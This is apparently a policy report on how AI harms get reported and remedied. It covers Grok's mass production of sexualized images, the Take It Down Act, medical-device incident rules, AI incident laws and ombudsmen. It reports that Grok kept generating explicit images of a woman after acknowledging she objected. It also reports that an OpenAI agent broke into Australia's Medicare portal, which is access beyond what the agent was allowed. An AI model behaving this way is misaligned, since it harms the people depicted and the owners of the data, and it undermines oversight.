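The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had warned in August that xAI's image generator was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized" (The Star, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*, 2026). Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported estimates that it made at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, or 190 a minute,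 including images of children (Malpas and Gerardy, *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images*).

Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, complained about Grok's pictures of her both to the chatbot and to X. She replied to Grok that she didn't consent. Grok acknowledged this but kept making pictures of her, which became more explicit, she told Nolan (2026) in *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she's considering legal action*. She also flagged posts to X, which deleted some and told her that others broke no rules, according to Hunter in *X users tell Grok to undress women and girls in photos*. One of the pictures used a photograph taken when she was 14.

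Her reply to Grok was a clear harm report. Grok restated it, but this evidently had no effect on the image generator. X could have let a woman who objected block Grok from editing her photographs, which would have helped her far more than deleting the pictures one at a time.

Grok also replied to other people who complained. On 2 January it told one of them that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" and gave links to the FBI and a child protection centre, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*. The pictures were still visible. As with ChatGPT's promise to escalate Brooks's case, readers could not tell whether the chatbot had any information about what the company's engineers were doing. Complaining publicly could also lead to more abuse. When a musician called Yukari protested on X, copycats asked Grok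 for even more explicit pictures of her.

X's safety team said on 3 January that X removes illegal content and suspends the accounts responsible, but it announced no change to Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). Deleting pictures could not have kept up, because at 190 pictures a minute, and one minute to review each, X would have needed 190 reviewers on duty day and night, or about 800 full-time staff.

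In January X began by limiting Grok's image editing to paying users, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation, which could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of global revenue, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, for paying users as well. By then California's attorney general had begun an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or opened inquiries, according to Channels TV (2026).

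The timing suggests that regulators got X to change the tool after two weeks of complaints had not. The timing doesn't prove it, because public anger was also growing and engineers need time to build a fix. Still, the case closely resembles the copyright experiment. Individual reports led X to delete some posts, but it changed the tool only when governments threatened the company.

The restrictions worked unevenly. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of Grok's pictures on X showed people in minimal clothing in late December, and under 10% did by 13 and 14 January. Grok's separate app and website, it found, still produced problematic pictures. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes tests in which nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok made sexualised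 pictures in 45 of 55 attempts, including 17 in which the reporters had told it that the purpose was to degrade the person.

Musk's companies still mainly blame users. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI sued a man in July who had used Grok to make sexualised pictures of adults and children. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Virginia alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users, Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. xAI, now owned by SpaceX, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. No court has ruled on the states' claims.

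### The Take It Down Act

The United States now has a law much like the one Li and colleagues called for. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate picture or video posted without consent, along with any identical copies they know of. The law covers AI-made "digital forgeries" as well as real pictures. The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

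A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the picture, a statement that the person pictured believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and contact details. The person pictured doesn't have to own the copyright. The FTC suggests that platforms number each request and send status updates. Unlike the EU's rules, the Act doesn't require platforms to explain their decisions.

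Little is known about the results of the removal duty. The FTC began by sending warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes. In September it was still asking the public to report platforms that miss the deadline, in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). As of early December, it doesn't seem to have announced any lawsuit or fine over the removal duty. Federal prosecutors have been busier with the Act's separate criminal part, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). The lack of announced FTC cases could mean that platforms are obeying or that the FTC is slow. The Act doesn't make platforms publish their removal times, so someone should repeat the X experiment using the new procedure.

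Critics object that the law invites false claims and excessive removal. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li says that legal pressure could work but that the harder question is "what else might come down along with it". Someone could use the procedure to remove an adult performer's lawful pictures or an embarrassing news photograph. Unlike a copyright notice, a removal request under the Act doesn't require a declaration under penalty of perjury. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for getting it restored, and it protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith.

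Platforms therefore have a strong financial incentive to delete reported pictures. If a picture is worth a dollar to the platform, deleting it makes financial sense whenever the chance of being fined for keeping it is above about 1 in 53,000. Reviewing the picture carefully costs more than a dollar, so a platform that cares only about money would delete every reported picture without checking it.

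Some bias toward removal is reasonable, because a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake but can't recall a nude that strangers have downloaded. The better remedy for false claims is to remove the picture quickly and then let the person who posted it appeal. Platforms could offer appeals voluntarily and stop accepting requests from people who lie, as AI developers should with people who make malicious reports about chatbot users.

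The law also leaves most of the work to victims. Li points out that they still have to search for their own pictures, report them, and start again when a copy appears on another site. Software can find identical copies, but people can often evade it with small edits.

### Whether the Act covers image generators

The Act applies to "covered platforms", which, according to The National Law Review, are public websites, apps and online services that either mainly provide a forum for users' posts or regularly publish or host non-consensual intimate material. X is clearly one, so the duty covers Grok's public replies there. The FTC's warning letters also treat nudify tools as covered platforms, though courts have yet to test this reading.

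The Act applies less clearly to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They mainly answer questions in private, and their developers could argue that they neither run a forum nor regularly publish such pictures. Even if the Act applied to these developers, it would only require them to remove a picture. Suppose the teacher's former pupil uses a chatbot to generate a nude of her, downloads it and posts it on a social network. She can make the network delete it within 48 hours. But the chatbot's developer may have no copy left to remove, and the Act doesn't require the developer to stop him from making another.

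The Act probably doesn't cover many of Grok's pictures either. It covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, but Grok on X generally refused to show people completely naked. Hunter reported that Mary Anne Franks, who leads a group that supports victims of sexual cybercrime, asked whether a picture of a woman clothed in dental floss counts under the law.

People can also make these pictures without any company's chatbot. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer has no reporting form for victims to use.

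Some governments have therefore banned the tools that create fake nude images. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but argues that the ban is far too broad to be constitutional. The EU has also banned nudifier apps, and its ban reportedly takes effect on 2 December 2026 (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026).

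### What deadlines improve

The copyright law that made X act so quickly requires prompt removal but sets no deadline in hours. Ignoring a notice can be expensive, though. The Take It Down Act sets a precise deadline, but so far there is no public record of fines. A deadline makes failures easier to prove because it defines what counts as late, but companies also need an incentive to meet it.

Deadlines work best when the right response is one simple act that an outsider can check, such as deleting a picture. They do much less to address the cause of the harm. At its estimated rate, Grok would have made about 547,000 more sexualised pictures in the 48 hours allowed for removing one.

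A company can also meet a deadline by rejecting more requests. The 48 hours start only when a request is valid, so a platform that rejects most requests as invalid could still have an excellent record of meeting the deadline. To catch this, an independent reviewer would need to check a sample of the rejected requests.

Many harm reports to AI developers involve no content to delete, and a deadline for replying could produce empty replies sooner. OpenAI's acknowledgement to Doe would have met a 48-hour limit. A deadline for investigating her report and telling her the decision would have been more useful.

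## Medical device makers' duty to investigate and report harm

When a maker of insulin pumps or pacemakers learns that one of its devices may have seriously hurt someone, it must investigate and tell a regulator by a set deadline. The United States has had a rule of this kind since 1984. Companies must report what regulators call adverse events, which are deaths, injuries or malfunctions that may be related to the product.

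The rule doesn't cover ChatGPT or its main rivals, because their developers don't sell them as medical devices. As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). But device makers have decades of experience in getting a complaint from whoever hears it to somebody who can find the cause, which OpenAI's support team failed to do.

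### One complaint about an insulin pump

Suppose a man's pump gives him too much insulin overnight and he wakes up in an ambulance. A week later, at his clinic, he mentions it to one of the maker's sales representatives.

In the United States, a device maker's time to report an event starts when it becomes aware of the event. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that a maker "becomes aware" when any of its employees does. The maker can't use the excuse that the news never reached the right department, so it has a strong reason to train its sales staff to pass complaints on. It must also have a formally designated unit to receive complaints.

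That unit logs the complaint, including the date, the device, the man's contact details and what happened. If it decides not to investigate, it must record why. Then it decides whether the event is reportable. Under the American rule, 21 CFR Part 803, the maker has 30 calendar days to report information "from any source" that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). A malfunction that hurt nobody is also reportable if it would probably cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. If the maker needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, it has five working days to report.

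The maker must then investigate the event and evaluate its cause. Staff phone the man, ask him to send the pump back, and test it when it arrives. If they haven't finished by the deadline, the maker can file what it knows, explain what is missing, and send the rest later.

The European deadlines are shorter. Under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017), a maker has 15 days to report a serious incident. The deadline is ten days if someone has died or has suffered an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and two days if the public faces a serious threat. The regulator monitors the maker's investigation, can start its own, and receives a final report with the conclusions. The European Commission has proposed extending the 15-day deadline to 30 days, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset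 medical devices regulation*.

Suppose the engineers find that a software update made the pump count one press of a button as two. They write a fix and test that it works without breaking anything else. Some months later they review new complaints to see whether the overdoses have stopped, and they check whether other models use the same code. The industry calls this process corrective and preventive action. The complaint review is probably the easiest step to skip, since by then everybody believes the problem is solved.

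The maker may also have to recall the pumps. In the United States, correcting the pumps' software while patients keep them at home can count as a recall. European makers must send users a notice that explains the fault "without understating the level of risk" and tells them what to do. Withdrawing a bad version of a chatbot's model is similar to a recall, but no comparable rule requires the developer to tell users what was wrong.

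The man with the pump may never hear any of this. American rules require the company to record any reply it sends him, but they don't require it to reply. The EU's rules on illegal content are better here, because they entitle the person who sends a notice to a decision. Under the EU's device rules, a patient can report an incident to the national regulator, which must inform the maker. The maker must then either file its own report or explain to the regulator why the incident isn't serious, and the regulator can overrule it. The mother in Utah who wrote to the FTC about ChatGPT had nobody who could demand such an explanation from OpenAI.

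### Why a suspected link is enough

Both the American and the European rule require a maker to report an incident if there is a reasonable possibility that the device contributed to it, even without proof. Under the European rule, a maker that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway.

This makes sense because a single case rarely proves that a device caused harm. The man with the pump might have miscounted his carbohydrates. Suppose ten patients report overdoses, and in each case there is a 20% chance that the pump was at fault. A maker that reported only probable faults would report none of them. Yet if the cases are independent, there is an 89% chance that the pump caused at least one overdose (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A regulator that receives all ten reports can see the pattern and ask for tests.

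An unnecessary report takes some staff time. In the United States, a report doesn't count as an admission that the device caused the harm, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to oppose filing one.

Makers must report serious harm even when the patient made a mistake. The FDA wants these reports because such mistakes often reflect poor labelling or a confusing interface. A pump maker that blamed the patient, as Nomi.AI's lead developer reportedly blamed users, would still have to report the injury.

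Under the American rule, a maker need not report harm if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor, reasonably concludes that the device did not cause or contribute to it. The maker must keep that person's reasoning on file. A general support worker, like those who answered Brooks, could not make this decision about a pump.

### Trend reporting

Most complaints aren't serious enough to report individually, but together they can reveal a serious fault. Article 88 of the European Union's device regulation therefore requires makers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of minor incidents or known side effects if the increase could make the device unacceptably risky.

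Suppose an AI developer normally gets 40 messages a month from people who say that a relative stays up all night talking to its chatbot. None of the messages describes an emergency. One month it gets 60. If nothing had changed, 60 or more messages would arrive by chance in only about one month in 500 (treating the messages as independent), so the developer should find out what happened.

The developer has to allow for growth. If it has 50% more users than before, it should expect 60 messages. It will also get false alarms if it watches many kinds of complaint. With 100 kinds at the same threshold, it would get about one false alarm every five months, which a small team could easily check.

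The regulation requires the maker to choose its statistical method and observation period in advance. Otherwise, the maker could look at a bad month and then decide that the rise was too small to matter.

### Late and missing reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on how well makers obey the American deadline. It covers the reports that makers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Physician's Weekly, 3,028 companies sent about 4.4 million reports, including 13,587 of deaths and about 1.55 million of injuries.

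The makers sent 71% of these reports on time, MedTech Dive reported. They sent 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% even later. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* said that more than 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, but that figure seems to include those with missing or invalid dates. Only about 600,000 were definitely late. If a maker doesn't record when it learned of an injury, no one can prove that its report was late, so a reporting system should automatically record the date each complaint arrives.

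Three makers accounted for more than half of the late reports. This is fairly encouraging, since the FDA could in principle halve the number of late reports by getting those three companies to report on time.

*Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* (2025), which covers the FDA's database of device reports from 1991 to 2022, found that makers took 89 days on average to report a malfunction. This is consistent with the finding that most reports are on time, because a few that arrive years late can raise the average a lot.

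Many events never reach the database. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of doctors, nurses and other health workers. About 45% had come across harm involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported any. The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely, so the gap is approximate. It probably understates how many events go unreported, because someone who saw ten events and reported one counts as having reported. Chatbot users and their families are presumably less likely to report harm than these health workers, who are trained professionals and whose employers often have a reporting procedure.

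*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about stand-alone medical software among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. Few people may have used such software then, or it may have been very safe. Some harm may also have gone unreported, because a person hurt by a program's bad advice has no broken part to show anyone and may not realise that the program was involved. Jim's family took months to connect Grok with his admission to a psychiatric facility.

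The same study found that makers had evaluated the device in only 37% of the reported events. A pump maker may be unable to evaluate a device because the hospital has thrown it away. But a chatbot developer usually holds the conversation on its own servers, so it can examine nearly every case if it doesn't delete any conversations.

### Philips's breathing machines

Philips sold machines that help people with sleep apnea breathe at night. The machines contained noise-reducing foam that could crumble, and users could inhale the particles or the gases it gave off. In June 2021 the company recalled millions of the machines.

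ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in 2023 that Philips had received more than 3,700 complaints about the foam in the 11 years before the recall, and had withheld most of them from the FDA. The FDA says it received 30 reports of crumbling foam between 2011 and April 2021, none describing an injury or death. Its inspectors concluded that Philips had known about the problem since at least 2015.

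Philips said it had assessed the complaints case by case. It has argued that later tests showed the foam was unlikely to cause appreciable harm, though the FDA found those tests inadequate. In 2024 the company agreed to restrictions on its American sales and to pay $1.1 billion to settle injury claims, without admitting fault.

The company's explanation may well be sincere, but the procedure it describes would still be a bad one. Somebody had to look at the complaints together, because a patient who finds black specks in a tube isn't obviously in danger, and an employee who considers only that patient can reasonably close the file.

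The case also shows that the regulator depends on the company to report harm, which is the system's weakest point. More than 95% of the reports in the FDA's database come from makers, according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals. A maker that decides not to report can keep the regulator from learning of a problem for years. The FDA can seize products and seek fines or prosecution, but it first has to know that something is wrong. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty unless users and families could also report to it directly.

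### Why report counts don't give a rate of harm

The FDA received 30 reports about the foam in the ten years before April 2021, and more than 116,000 between then and the end of 2023, including 561 that mentioned a death. Reports rose because the recall led patients to suspect their machines and Philips to review its old complaints. Many of the new reports may describe illnesses that the foam didn't cause.

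The number of reports alone doesn't show how often a product harms people, because it also depends on how many people use the product and what share of the harm they report. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and its developer gets 100 reports of serious harm. If people report one harm in ten, the chatbot has harmed 1,000 users, or one in 10,000. If they report one in 1,000, it has harmed 100,000 users, or one in 100.

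Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched a public database of AI incidents for chatbot conversations that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two for 2024 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the 12 matching entries for 2025 described individual people, and those six account for almost none of the rise. The others were safety tests and broad stories, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. One company's decision to publish an estimate can therefore change the total more than all the cases journalists found.

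They suggest comparing trends in reported harm and use instead. If reports of harm grow faster than use, the product is probably getting more dangerous, even if nobody knows the true rate of harm. This works as long as people report the same share of harm over time, so it fails when a recall or a famous lawsuit changes that share. AI developers are in a better position than these researchers because they know how much people use their products. They can also have clinicians read a random sample of conversations, with privacy safeguards, and estimate the rate of harm without relying on reports.

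### Incident laws for AI

Four laws require, or will soon require, AI developers to report incidents, and two of them closely resemble the device rules. *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act has the same basic deadlines of 15, ten and two days. A provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and must then investigate.

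Article 73 covers only high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices, and at present it applies to almost nothing. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Union's *Article 113*. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that make a system high-risk until December 2027 for some kinds of system and August 2028 for others. Even then, a system already on the market will generally be exempt unless its maker significantly changes its design. An ordinary chatbot probably won't be high-risk.

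Article 55 matters more for chatbots. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show in another way that it complies with Article 55.

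California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027. Both are aimed at disasters.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who is told | Can a user's report trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of rules protecting fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law | The national regulator, or the EU's AI Office if one company made both the model and the system | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
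| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for cybersecurity; 2 for infrastructure | The AI Office and, where relevant, national regulators | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage; injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | In principle; the public can also report to the Office |
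| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly the same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | In principle, from 2027 |

The code is the only one of the four that calls for developers to help users report. Signatories have to tell users and other outsiders about direct reporting channels, but only "if available", so a company without a good channel apparently doesn't have to build one. They must also look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media posts. Under that rule, OpenAI couldn't ignore a hospital admission just because the family told a newspaper instead of the company.

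Mengesha and colleagues criticise the European rules for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious, and for not requiring anyone to combine or publish the reports. Anyone can search the FDA's database of device makers' reports, which is how Everhart and colleagues could check the reports' dates. Nobody outside the AI Office can check the dates of AI developers' reports.

The EU omnibus bans nudifier apps, and the ban gives user reports some legal force. It can also apply to a general image generator if intimate pictures made without consent are a foreseeable result and the developer lacks adequate safeguards, including measures "to correct observed or reported misuse". If the teacher tells a developer that its product made a nude of her, the developer still doesn't have to answer her, but doing nothing weakens its defence against the ban.

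### A hospital stay after three weeks with a chatbot

On Monday 7 December 2026, a woman in Lyon writes to OpenAI about her brother. He spent most of three weeks talking to ChatGPT, stopped sleeping, and came to believe he had to deliver a message to the president. He has been in a psychiatric ward since Thursday. This table gives the reporting deadline under each set of rules. For comparison, the first two rows treat ChatGPT as if it were a medical device. The California and New York rows assume that the brother lives in that state.

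| Rule | Is the hospital stay reportable? | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| European device rules | Probably, as an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 17 December |
| American device rules | If his condition was life-threatening, or he needed treatment to prevent permanent harm | 6 January |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes, if ChatGPT's involvement is reasonably likely | 22 December |
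| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because ChatGPT is not a high-risk system | None |
| California, SB 53 | No | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, and it isn't in force yet | None |

In practice, only the European code helps. It covers serious harm to "mental and/or physical" health. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treats a condition that requires a hospital stay as serious harm, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). That guidance concerns high-risk systems and was still a draft in July 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. But the AI Office would have trouble defending a different meaning of serious harm for chatbots.

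The code's reporting deadlines refer to harm to "a person's health" and don't require a minimum number of victims, so they arguably cover one man's illness. OpenAI could object, with some force, that his illness isn't a systemic risk, because the rest of the code deals with systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

OpenAI's first report would have to identify the model, describe the harm and the events that led to it, list the evidence of ChatGPT's involvement, and state what the company is doing. Its staff could not write this without reading the conversations. If the case is still open, OpenAI must send an update within four weeks of the first report, so by 19 January if it filed on 22 December. It must also send a final report analysing the cause within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The code doesn't specify when a case like this is resolved, and the man's discharge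 from hospital and a repair to the model could be months apart.

The starting point of the 15 days is also less strict than in the American device rules, because the period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a support worker replies to the sister with advice about settings, or a support chatbot answers her and no employee reads the email, OpenAI could claim that it never became aware. Developers should adopt the FDA's approach and start the 15 days when anyone working for them receives the report. They should treat a report received by their support software the same way.

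The company must also preserve the evidence. Article 73 forbids the provider of a high-risk system to alter it, before telling the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Taken literally, this could delay an urgent repair. A developer can avoid this by saving a copy of the faulty model and its settings, then fixing the live version at once. The code requires signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years, which would be long enough for most families who take months to realise what happened.

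If the brother had died, the deadline under the code would have been 17 December. California would still have required nothing, because even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight victims, would have fallen far short of the state's threshold for catastrophic harm.

Companies may fear that a report will be treated as an admission of wrongdoing, since families' lawyers would want to read it. The European Commission states that a report isn't an admission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the firm says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

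None of these rules entitles the sister to an answer. OpenAI could investigate her brother's case thoroughly, file every report on time and still never write back to her. She can complain to the AI Office if she believes OpenAI has broken the AI Act. The omnibus allows the Office to use its investigative powers after such a complaint, but doesn't require it to.

### Telling the people affected

In December 2025 more than 40 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Character.AI and xAI. They were worried about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked the companies to test models for this behavior before release, establish recall procedures, and publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs. They also asked the companies to notify users directly if a chatbot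 had exposed them to potentially harmful outputs, much as companies notify customers whose data has leaked.

In their letter, the attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026 and warned that harmful outputs could break existing state laws. The letter is not a law, but attorneys general can sue.

Notifying users that a chatbot may have harmed them is harder than notifying them of a data leak. After a leak of passwords, the company knows whose passwords they were and has a simple message to send. A message that begins "our chatbot may have encouraged you to believe something false" could frighten a person who is in the middle of a delusion, or convince him that OpenAI is part of a plot. If the classifiers used to select recipients are poor, most of the messages would also go to people who had been well. A developer should probably start with users who have reported harm themselves,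 and let clinicians write and test the message before sending it more widely.

Sometimes the people affected have never used the product. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

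The AI laws in the table would have done little for the Australians. The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but the report goes to authorities in the EU. California's law covers the theft of a developer's own model, but it covers a model breaking into somebody else's computer only if the consequences are grave enough. Australian privacy law requires organisations to notify people when a leak of their data is likely to cause serious harm. However, that duty falls mainly on the organisation holding the data, which can't warn anyone about a break-in it hasn't noticed.

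A developer that learns its agent has entered someone else's system should therefore tell the owner first, within a day or two, and hand over a log of everything the agent opened. The owner can identify the people whose records were opened and contact them. In this case the effects were apparently small enough that individual warnings may not have been necessary, but that decision belonged to the Australian government, which could not make it for at least two months after the breach.

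## Ombudsmen and other outside complaint bodies

If OpenAI ignored the sister in Lyon, or gave her an answer she thought was wrong, a court would be the only body obliged to decide her case. A customer who has a dispute with a British bank can take it to an ombudsman, which is cheaper than going to court. An ombudsman is an independent person or body that examines complaints against an organisation. Some ombudsmen can order a company to pay hundreds of thousands of pounds, while others can only listen and advise.

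The table compares three kinds of ombudsman with an American system in which a regulator passes complaints on to companies.

| Body | What it can order | Who pays for it | What evidence it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman inside an organisation | Nothing | The organisation | Whatever people choose to share |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta must restore or remove a particular post | Meta, through a trust | What Meta supplies, and statements from users and the public |
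| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | A firm must compensate a customer or put things right for her | Financial firms, which cannot opt out | Whatever it requires from the firm, by law |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint system | Nothing in an individual case, though it expects companies to reply | The Federal Reserve | The complaint and the company's reply |

### Ombudsmen inside organisations

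Universities, government agencies and some large companies employ their own ombudsmen. People describe a problem in confidence to the ombudsman, who explains the rules, suggests ways to raise the problem and may carry messages between the two sides. The ombudsman can also warn the organisation's leaders about a pattern of problems without naming anyone.

Confidentiality makes it easier for frightened people to come forward, but confidential ombudsmen generally don't accept formal notice on the organisation's behalf, so telling one about a danger doesn't count as telling the organisation. If Doe had described her stalker only to a confidential ombudsman at OpenAI, the company could have argued that nobody had notified it. If an AI developer offers users a confidential ombudsman, the ombudsman should explain this at the start and offer to help them file a harm report.

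OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives employees and contractors a confidential channel for reporting misconduct or worries about AI safety, anonymously if they like. The compliance department runs the channel and is part of the company's management, so it lacks an ombudsman's independence. OpenAI aims to confirm receipt of misconduct reports within two working days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for AI safety concerns and doesn't treat its review of them as a formal investigation. The review checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information.

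Users can't use this channel, but employees could use it on their behalf. The policy's examples of safety concerns include a model that produces unsafe or misleading outputs that could cause harm, which is what Brooks reported in 2025. A support worker who got an email like his today could send it to compliance, if they recognised it as a safety concern.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020. Users who have lost an internal appeal at Meta over a post can apply to the Board, which picks a small number of cases that raise important questions. The Board has 20 members and makes "binding decisions on individual content", according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It also recommends changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to respond to these recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

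Very few people who appeal get a decision. By the end of 2021, users had sent the Board more than a million appeals, and it had decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. It has worked faster since, partly by issuing short decisions when Meta admits a mistake as soon as the Board selects a case. But the Board was never meant to settle everyone's complaint. According to one of the Board's founding members, writing in Just Security, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly had the idea of a "Supreme Court" for Facebook.

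The Board made 317 recommendations to Meta between 2021 and its annual report for 2024. For 74% of them, Meta had carried out the recommendation, was doing so, or said that it already did what the Board wanted (Oversight Board, *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*). The last group shouldn't count as evidence of the Board's influence, since Meta says it was already doing those things. But the Board's advice has led to some changes, such as labels on AI-made content. By December 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations (Turner 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). That month, looking back on five years, the Board admitted to frustrations in its work (Dawn, *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*).

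One weakness of Meta's Oversight Board is that it depends on the company for evidence. In 2021 the Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. The Board learned how large the programme was after a whistleblower gave documents to the press.

Meta must follow its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, but a similar board for chatbots would have little use for that power, because a chatbot's private answer usually leaves nothing to restore or take down. The board would be more useful for advising on how the model should behave, though the developer could decline that advice.

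### The UK Financial Ombudsman Service

Parliament created the Financial Ombudsman Service to settle disputes between financial firms and their customers out of court. Suppose a woman in Leeds loses £9,000 to a scam and her bank refuses to refund her. She must first complain to the bank, which generally has eight weeks to send a final reply. If it turns her down, she normally has six months to take the case to the Ombudsman, free of charge. She can also go there if the eight weeks pass without a reply, so the bank can't block her complaint by ignoring it. Doe had no comparable body to turn to when OpenAI stopped writing to her.

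When a customer complains about a bank, a caseworker collects evidence from both sides and gives an initial view. Many cases end there, but either side can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. By law, the ombudsman must decide what is "fair and reasonable", as HM Treasury explains in its response to a recent consultation. The decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still sue.

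The Financial Ombudsman Service can award up to £455,000 for something a firm has done since April 2019, according to its *FCA confirms increase award limits*. It raises £86 million a year from the industry through a compulsory levy, and also charges a bank £680 for each case, even if the bank wins. A bank disputing a £300 claim therefore saves money by paying it. This helps customers with small claims, but it also rewards some weak claims.

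The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,600 complaints in the year to March 2026 and resolved more than 224,000, finding for the customer in 30% (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*). It received another 110,500 between April and September (Professional Adviser, *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September*, 2026).

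The Financial Ombudsman Service is getting faster but still isn't quick. Between April and June 2026, it closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation, up from 46% a year earlier (*Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27*, 2026). Those three months don't include any wait before the investigation or the eight weeks the bank may take to respond, so the woman in Leeds could easily wait five months for her money.

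Financial firms receive about 17 complaints for every one that reaches the Ombudsman. They received about 3.7 million in 2025 and upheld more than half of them, according to figures in Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m* (2026). The Ombudsman probably influences how firms handle many of the other 16, because firms know that an unhappy customer can appeal at the firm's expense. But nobody can observe how firms would treat those customers without an Ombudsman.

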